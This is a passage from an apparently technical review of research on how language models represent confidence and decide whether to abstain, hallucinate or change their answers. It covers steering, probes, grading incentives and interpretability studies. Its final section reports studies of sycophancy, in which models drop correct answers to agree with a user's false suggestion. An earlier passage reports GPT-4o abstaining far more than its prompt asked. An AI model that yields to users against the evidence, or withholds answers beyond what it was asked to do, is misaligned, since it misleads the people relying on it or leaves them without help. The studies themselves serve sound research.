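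Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. From the strongest low-confidence push to the strongest high-confidence push, Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43%, and right answers rose from about 20% to 50%. Steering therefore changed the number of wrong answers mainly by changing how often Gemma answered.

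It is less certain what the vector represents. Gemma's confidence in its answer averaged 0.64 in one group of questions and 0.29 in the other, but its probability of abstaining also differed, averaging 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. A vector that captured only the choice between answering and abstaining, and nothing about how likely the answer is to be right, should still change how often the model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues took the vector from the second phase because steering vectors usually work best in the context they come from. A vector from the first phase, where abstaining was not an option, would have separated confidence from the choice more cleanly. The researchers also report no comparison with random vectors of the same size.

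### What the mediation analysis adds

Steering could change abstention in two ways. It might lower Gemma's confidence in an answer from 60% to 40%, so that the model abstains under the same rule. Or it might leave confidence at 60% but change the rule, so that 60% is no longer enough for the model to answer. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect comes from each.

The team attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the decision rule. The confidence share rose to 71.0% when they accounted for question difficulty, and was 70.5% when they measured difficulty from Gemma's own runs instead of GPT-4o's. Some direct effect of steering also remained. The shares don't have to add up to 100% because the regression is not linear.

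However, the analysis defines the change in confidence as the change in the margin $m$, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. If a question had the average probabilities without steering, 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining, the margin would be 0.12, and steering that lowered it by more than 0.12 would make the model abstain by definition. The 67.1% therefore partly measures how far steering moved the model towards the decision the analysis is trying to explain. A better measure would use only the relative probabilities of the four answers and so exclude the probability of abstaining.

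### Telling models how confident to be

In the fourth phase, the team changed the rule for when to answer, without altering the models' internal states. They prompted each model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, answer if that likelihood was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask another model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

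GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became slightly more accurate. The threshold and first-phase confidence had about equally large effects. Adding confidence to a regression on the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, the threshold at which it abstained half the time, $T_{50}$, would have equalled its confidence. The fitted rule was instead

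$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with both quantities in per cent. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. At 60% confidence, it did so at a threshold of about 10%. It was therefore far more cautious than the prompt asked it to be, especially when its confidence was low. The multiplier on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, where 1 would mean that a point of confidence offsets exactly one point of threshold.

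Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the original prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so high abstention was not unique to the chosen prompt. But choosing a prompt for its high abstention rate makes Gemma look more responsive than it would with an arbitrary one. Even with the chosen prompt, confidence added little to what the threshold already predicted, raising the pseudo-R² from 0.342 to 0.368.

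### Stated confidence and the readiness to commit

The team also showed each model its first-phase answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying right answers, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60 across the four models. But it helped predict abstention in all four, even when the regression already included token probability and the other predictors. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215.

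This is odd if models abstain because they detect that an answer is probably wrong, since a signal that barely tracks correctness should then add very little. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In this follow-up, models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence scale. For token probability, the two AUROCs were about equal.

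A gap like this could arise without any separate readiness to commit to an answer. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, confidence will predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The test assumes that token probability captures most of the model's information about whether its answer is right, which is plausible for single-digit answers.

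Gemma 4 31B's hidden states fit the same account. A linear probe applied immediately after the model's answer, before any prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so the state that predicted abstention was largely separate from the one that predicted errors.

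The follow-up also includes a cleaner steering test. Kumaran built a vector from the difference between hidden states with high and low stated confidence, recorded when abstaining was not an option, and removed the component it shared with a similar vector for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with this vector made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Steering along the component specific to token probability also changed abstention. The test answers part of the objection to the original vector, because the prompt that produced the hidden states did not offer abstention. But it covers only one model and 200 questions, and if the hidden states already contain a readiness to commit to an answer, the new vector may include that too.

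Stated confidence and token probability do not fully explain the model's decision to abstain. In the original study, Gemma 3's hidden state just before its first-phase answer still predicted later abstention (AUROC 0.77) after the team removed what those two signals explained. Difficulty, topic and the full set of answer probabilities did not account for the remaining predictive information either, and the team leaves open what it represents.

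### Other prompts and higher stakes

The original experiment used only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. Kumaran's follow-up extends the link between stated confidence and abstention to four reasoning models and to free-form answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations. These tests did not include steering, so the causal evidence still comes from multiple-choice questions.

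How often a model abstains depends heavily on how the prompt describes the choice. In the follow-up, GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt included a warning to be cautious, and on 35% when the same prompt omitted it. A model's implicit threshold therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Independent studies have found a weaker link between confidence and action. Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested models with a game in which they could either answer a question or delegate it. In most models, earlier token probabilities or correctness predicted which questions they delegated, even after controls for the questions' surface features. But Ackerman describes models' ability to act on their confidence as quite limited and dependent on context.

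Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more cautious when mistakes cost more. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile on average only if $c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0$, which gives

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% confident when the penalty is 1 point, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. The researchers tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam.

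The models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100, and they kept answering nearly every question. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

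These results don't directly contradict the fourth phase of the original experiment, because the tasks differed. That phase's prompt gave the threshold as a percentage, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a penalty from which the models had to work out the threshold. A model could also abstain more often when its confidence is low without adjusting to the penalty for a mistake. But Llama's 4% abstention rate and Gemma's response to the original prompt show the same tendency not to abstain, so the models' use of confidence seems to depend on a prompt that gets them to abstain.

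Wang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software had applied the rule to each model's stated confidence. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved for all ten models. GPT-5-nano's average, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, close to the score for abstaining on every question.

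## Why does a model that registers doubt still give an answer?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test in which the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn. The answers disagreed, so repeated sampling would have revealed the model's uncertainty, but the model still gave a date each time.

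Researchers have proposed four explanations for errors like this. Training and grading may reward guessing. A familiar name may switch off the model's tendency to decline to answer. The wording may sound sure even when the model's answers vary. Or the right answer may be detectable in the middle layers but replaced by a wrong one at the last layer.

### Training and grading that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make factual errors even if its training text contained none. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. They prove that a model that often gets these judgements wrong must also often write false statements:

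$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate when judging an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false responses it could plausibly give. $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total the training text gives them.

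A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and $\delta$ is 1%, at least 18.5% of its own birthday statements must be false. A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but its predictions would match the training text poorly and $\delta$ would be large. Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated.

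Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. For these, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the total probability of unseen items. The exact guarantee is lower than 20% by about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and about 12 with a million, and any miscalibration lowers it further.

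In this account, errors can come from poor methods as well as rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, got it right by spelling the word out, so the cause was a poor method rather than a missing fact.

None of this explains why a finished assistant guesses instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only from a fixed database and declining everything else. They think models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a wild guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.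 The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a required confidence $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. As with the penalties that Wang and colleagues tested, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. If the required confidence is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would have an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ for answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, its expected score for answering would be +0.6.

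The models in Wang and colleagues' study kept answering under heavy penalties, so announcing a penalty isn't enough to change how existing models behave. The proposal is more likely to work by changing which models developers train and promote, and that effect would take longer to show.

The claim about pre-training is proved under stated assumptions. The claim about grading rests on a calculation of what a score-maximising model would do and a survey of benchmarks, not on a comparison of models trained under different grading rules. OpenAI's plain-language account, *why language models hallucinate*, states the grading claim modestly, saying that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but most of them encourage guessing. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both claims.

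Grading can't fully explain this behaviour either. A model that only maximised right-or-wrong scores would never abstain, but in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* even Gemma 3 27B, which answered readily, sometimes declined. A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same questions, penalise wrong answers in only some of them, and compare how confident each copy has to be before it answers.

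### A refusal that familiar names switch off

A model that has learned in training to decline some questions must somehow distinguish them internally from the rest. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of these directions, often called features, correspond to concepts people can recognise.

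The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features where the share of known entities that activated the feature differed greatly, in either direction, from the share of unknown ones, on all four types of entity. One such feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

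These features affect whether a model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the smaller model. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time. When they altered its weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so fine-tuning apparently used a distinction the base model already represented.

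The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Some attention heads in later layers fetch facts about a name, and they give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature reduced that weight even for well-known names. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that little information flows from an unfamiliar name to the point where the model answers. However, the steering vectors used to strengthen the feature were about twice as long as the hidden states they changed, which is a very large intervention. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

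In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt. They checked the result by changing the corresponding features in the real model.

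Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat format, it continued the sentence with "Pickleball". In the chat format, its reply was an apology for not finding a definitive record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. For Michael Jordan, features associated with him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. In this account, the model answers only when features for something familiar suppress its default of declining.

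The intervention results mostly fit this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features, and suppressing these strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by him too.

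So the model seems to use familiarity with a name as a stand-in for knowing the answer. Once it no longer refuses, a well-known paper from the right field is a reasonable guess. The result looks much like the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe.

The evidence shows that this mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how many hallucinations it explains. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among these successes. The interventions needed to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. A better estimate would require asking the model hundreds of questions about people it recognises but knows little about, and checking whether activity in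 the "known" features predicts which questions it answers falsely.

### Doubt that does not reach the wording

Signs of doubt can also persist when a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat version of an earlier Gemma model that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Among the questions the model didn't decline, the feature's activity just before the answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The model's wording may not reflect such a signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for entities it didn't know.

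*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap between a model's doubt and its wording. Verbal uncertainty is how doubtful an answer sounds. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more of it than "Bournemouth", although both give the same answer. To measure it, a second language model reads several sampled answers and scores how much doubt each one expresses. This differs from asking the model to state its confidence.

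Researchers built a steering vector for verbal uncertainty at each layer. They took a model's average hidden state on the questions it had answered most doubtfully and subtracted its average on those it had answered most firmly. Adding this vector made Llama, Mistral and Qwen models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A vector built from trivia questions also worked on two other sets of questions.

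How doubtful a model sounded was often a poor guide to how much its answers varied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. Some of this mismatch is harmless, as when a model says "I don't know" in every sample and so has high verbal uncertainty but zero semantic entropy. The mismatch is harmful when the answers vary widely but each one sounds certain.

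Ji and colleagues used semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty to detect hallucinations. Across three models and three datasets, each measure had an average AUROC of 0.67, and a classifier that combined them reached 0.72. But they counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so verbal uncertainty can improve the score just by distinguishing refusals from answers. The improvement over semantic entropy was largest on PopQA, where refusals were most common, so refusals probably explain part of the improvement.

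They then steered the models to express more doubt when their answers varied but their wording was firm. The strength of the push was

$$\alpha = \text{clip}(\text{SU} - \text{VU},\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max})$$

where SU is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and VU is verbal uncertainty. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.2, the push is 0.6, provided that this is below the maximum. If the wording already expresses at least as much doubt as the varied answers suggest, there is no push. These are the average results before and after steering:

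| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

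Confident false answers fell by about 30% on average, but the models didn't get more questions right. Llama-3.1-8B gave about 10 fewer confident false answers per 100 questions, and roughly 3 of those 10 became false answers with a hedge. Refusals rose by about 9 per 100 questions, and about 2 of those replaced correct answers.

The verbal uncertainty direction also doesn't account for the whole effect. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B along random directions by the same amount, confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, over two fifths of the reduction they got with the real direction. On TriviaQA, the random directions produced about three quarters of the reduction from the real direction. On the other two datasets, the real direction did much better than the random ones, so it has an effect of its own.

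These results show that researchers can change how sure a model sounds without giving it new knowledge, but not why it sounded sure in the first place. The method also doesn't help with errors that a model repeats in every sample, because there is no gap to correct.

### A right answer that loses at the last layer

Some errors need a different explanation, because the model seems to have the right answer available. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied how the model comes to give a wrong answer in these cases. They looked only at the first token of the answer, and checked whether they could detect the right token in the middle layers and whether the last layer ranked it first.

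To detect it, they compared the right token with up to eight decoys taken from the answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. They called the right token readable if it scored higher than every decoy. They computed the scores with three methods. The logit lens converts a middle layer's hidden state directly into token scores, as if it came from the last layer. A tuned version first corrects for differences between the layers. The third method is a trained probe.

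One study tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA. When the last layer ranked a wrong token first, the logit lens could still recover the right one in 23% to 42% of cases, the tuned lens in 33% to 43% and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A probe trained on random labels scored 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. So some information about the right answer was present more often than chance would explain.

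But "readable" is a fairly weak standard. The decoys did not have to include the wrong answer the model gave, so that answer could have been ahead in every layer. The three methods also often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

Ruscio and Thompson describe what happens at the last layer with a selection margin. With $z_a$ for the score of the right token and $z_b$ for the score of its strongest competitor, the margin is

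$$M = z_a - z_b$$

The right token wins if the margin is positive. Its score is how far the final hidden state points in that token's direction, called its support, multiplied by the token's fixed length. The main experiment raised the right token's support to the level typical of questions the model answers correctly.

Suppose the right token has a support of 7 and a length of 2, so its score is 14, and a wrong token scores 16, so the margin is −2. Raising the support to 9 raises the right token's score to 18. The two tokens' directions usually overlap, so the wrong token's score also rises a little, say to 17. The margin is now +1, and the right token wins. If the wrong token had started at 18, it would have risen to 19 and still won.

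This edit put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%. Lowering the wrong token's support instead worked in about 3% to 8%. The edit worked less consistently in five newer Qwen3 models, from 47% of failures in the smallest model to 85% in the largest.

These numbers are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they look. The researchers had to know the right answer to know which token to raise, and the edit also worked when the right token was not readable. When they paired failures where the right token was readable with failures where it was not, matching them on margin, the readable ones recovered less often. They consider this comparison provisional for the original eight models because of a problem with matching records, but the Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern. The edit shows that more support is enough to change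 the first token, but not that the model had the answer and held it back.

When Ruscio and Thompson made the edit during generation and let the model finish its answer, only 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures turned into correct answers. Several names can share a first token, so a model pushed to begin with "San" might write "San Francisco" when the answer is "San Diego". The edit also doesn't directly control the later tokens, which depend on new hidden states.

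The best evidence that a model can fail to give an answer it is able to produce comes from changing the prompt's format. One experiment used pairs of prompts containing the same question, which the model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". Copying the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one made the right token the most likely one in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The same fact can therefore get enough support in one format and too little in another, which may be how some errors made despite knowledge arise. However, there were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, and the experiment doesn't show why the failing format gave the answer less support.

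A model may favour common words whatever the question. The average final hidden state over many questions already favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and it gave higher scores to tokens that are frequent in ordinary text. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures, so this preference is not the main obstacle to a correct answer.

All these figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version mistakenly applied the model's final rescaling step twice. The resulting scores agreed with the model's first choice as little as 16% of the time, against 96% to 100% after the correction. The first version also reported that raising the right token's support almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B, but the revised figure is 91%. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their division of models into two types, which depended on that result.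 They also changed the prompts, so the mistake may not explain the whole difference.

### Which accounts can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages. Grading could explain why developers end up with models that answer too readily, and features for familiar names could explain how a particular model comes to answer a particular question, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

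Name recognition and selection mostly explain different errors. If Claude 3.5 Haiku never learned which papers Karpathy wrote, it has no right answer that could be lost at the last layer, and it should have declined to answer. If the right answer is available, the model is right to attempt the question, and the failure comes later. Selection therefore explains why an answer is wrong better than it explains why the model gave one. Ruscio and Thompson also did not measure the models' uncertainty.

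Name recognition and confident wording could be parts of the same failure. A familiar name might suppress the "can't answer" features and so keep the wording firm, even when the model gives a different answer in each sample. Researchers could test this by measuring the "known entity" features on questions where the answers vary. If so, the features should be more active when the wording is firm than when it is hedged.

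The findings agree less on what a model does by default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with and without an answer. They used a margin much like Ruscio and Thompson's, but theirs compared the most probable token that would begin an abstention with the most probable other token. The sign of this margin, measured before the model wrote anything, matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

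The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The share varied from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a failure of control, meaning the model has the information it needs to abstain but doesn't act on it. The 27% doesn't establish that by itself, because in the bell-curve model used earlier, any signal with an AUROC of 0.81 and a threshold halfway between the two groups would also miss about 27% of the unanswerable questions.

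A second result supports their interpretation better. They selected the attention heads and feed-forward layers that seemed to matter most for the margin, typically about 5% of the total, and trained a small classifier on the activity of these components. The classifier's decisions about whether to answer were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the margin, and the improvement carried over to new benchmarks. The components therefore contain information about whether a question is answerable, and some of that information is lost by the time the model chooses its first token.

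Nguyen and colleagues suggest that abstention loses out because earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and later layers push towards abstention but often too weakly to reverse it. This is nearly the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal seems to be active from the start and recognising a name turns it off. But Nguyen and colleagues studied different models, and they used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, where an unfamiliar name is not usually the problem.

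The way they labelled the components also makes the order of events less certain. They gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They called a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open, and "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close. But by their own derivation, a gate tends to stay open when its component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that did nothing on answerable questions and pushed towards abstention on unanswerable ones would meet that condition, so it would tend to be labelled "commitment-promoting".

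This could explain why amplifying the "commitment-promoting" components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, while amplifying the "abstention-promoting" ones a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered. The abstention signals may be too weak, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, or the "abstention-promoting" label may not pick out the components that carry them. Researchers could find out what the default is by putting questions about invented and familiar names to the same open models and measuring at each layer whether the components' combined contribution favours answering or abstaining.

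## Can uncertainty explain odd behaviour other than false answers?

Language models also drop correct answers when a user objects, repeat the same sentence endlessly and fail partway through long tasks. Uncertainty could plausibly explain all three, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. It is best for changed answers, because researchers can measure a model's uncertainty before a user objects and then check whether it predicts that the model will change its answer.

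### Giving way to a user

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, ran this test on six open models and GPT-5.4. They put each ten-option question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy of its choices. They then gave the model four of the options. Once it had chosen, they suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked for a final decision. The table shows how often the models switched to the suggestion, depending on whether their choices had varied at all in the first step:

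| Questions | All seven models, choices never varied | All seven models, choices varied | GPT-5.4, choices never varied | GPT-5.4, choices varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, models switched more often when they were uncertain, although the difference was tiny in a few. The largest gap was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the switching rate rose from 7% to 77%. That gap is based on few questions, because the rates imply that Llama's choices varied on only about 4% of the economics questions, or roughly 35.

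Uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the switching, because the models also gave way on many questions where their choices never varied. If they had switched no more often when uncertain than when certain, the average switch rate on each task would have fallen by only 2 to 3 percentage points, from overall rates between 13% and 31%.

Guo and colleagues attribute switching at zero entropy to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which models can acquire from training on human preferences. Sycophancy is the main alternative to uncertainty as an explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. They acknowledge that this would require comparing instruction-tuned models with their base versions. Zero entropy also doesn't rule out uncertainty, because post-training can make sampled answers agree while the hidden states still carry signs of error.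 Some of the switching that looks sycophantic could therefore come from uncertainty that sampling missed.

Models also switched more often when the suggested answer was the wrong answer they had chosen most often in the first step. Attributing the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists generally raised the switch rate too, and in Mistral and Qwen it did so even at zero entropy.

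*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reactions to advice with what their confidence would justify. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then reported the choice of another, fictitious language model and stated that model's accuracy. This prompt either showed or hid Gemma's original answer.

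If Gemma's confidence in its answer is $c$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that Gemma's answer is right:

$$P = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

This is below one half exactly when $c$ is less than $a$, so Gemma should switch only if it is less confident than the adviser is accurate. With the original answer hidden, Gemma needed far more confidence than that to keep its choice:

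| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma should have ignored an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question, because its advice is no better than a coin toss. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice moved it 1.10 times as far. For example, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, Gemma's confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, low enough for Gemma to switch its answer.

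After receiving opposing advice, Gemma switched its answer 39% of the time when its original answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain this difference, because when the researchers replaced the original answer with an obviously wrong one in an easier task, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time.

Initial confidence therefore predicts whether a model changes its answer, and switching drops sharply above a certain confidence level. Part of this link is automatic, because when the prompt hid the original answer and gave no advice, Gemma was in effect answering afresh, and a low-probability answer is likely to change on a second draw. Neither study altered a model's confidence directly while keeping the question and the advice the same, so they don't show that low confidence causes switching. A hard question could cause both.

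### What the objection says

Models change their answers less often when a user only expresses doubt than when the user makes a specific claim. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers 4% to 11% of the time after "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% of the time after a user asserted something false.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of telling a model it is wrong from the effect of offering it a different answer. Repeating the question or agreeing with the model almost never corrected a mistake. Supplying the correct answer did so at least four times as often, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong. Telling a model it was wrong without offering another answer could make it abandon a correct answer, but rarely led it to correct a wrong one.

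Tran then followed 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B had not corrected when asked the same question a second time. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. Doubt alone wouldn't have led the model to the right answers, because it needed information from the user.

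The study also shows why it matters which signal stands for uncertainty. Tran measured four of them on the same Qwen conversations:

- Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising.
- The average probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns.
- P(True), the model's estimate that its own answer is true, hardly moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer.
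- A linear probe, trained on first answers and then left unchanged, rose both when a wrong answer stayed wrong and when the model switched to the correct one.

The model would seem to be growing less sure judging by its stated confidence, but often more sure judging by its token probabilities. The probe seems to track whether the model keeps an answer, not whether the answer is true. But this held on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, and failed on four other models. Tran did no steering, so these results are correlations.

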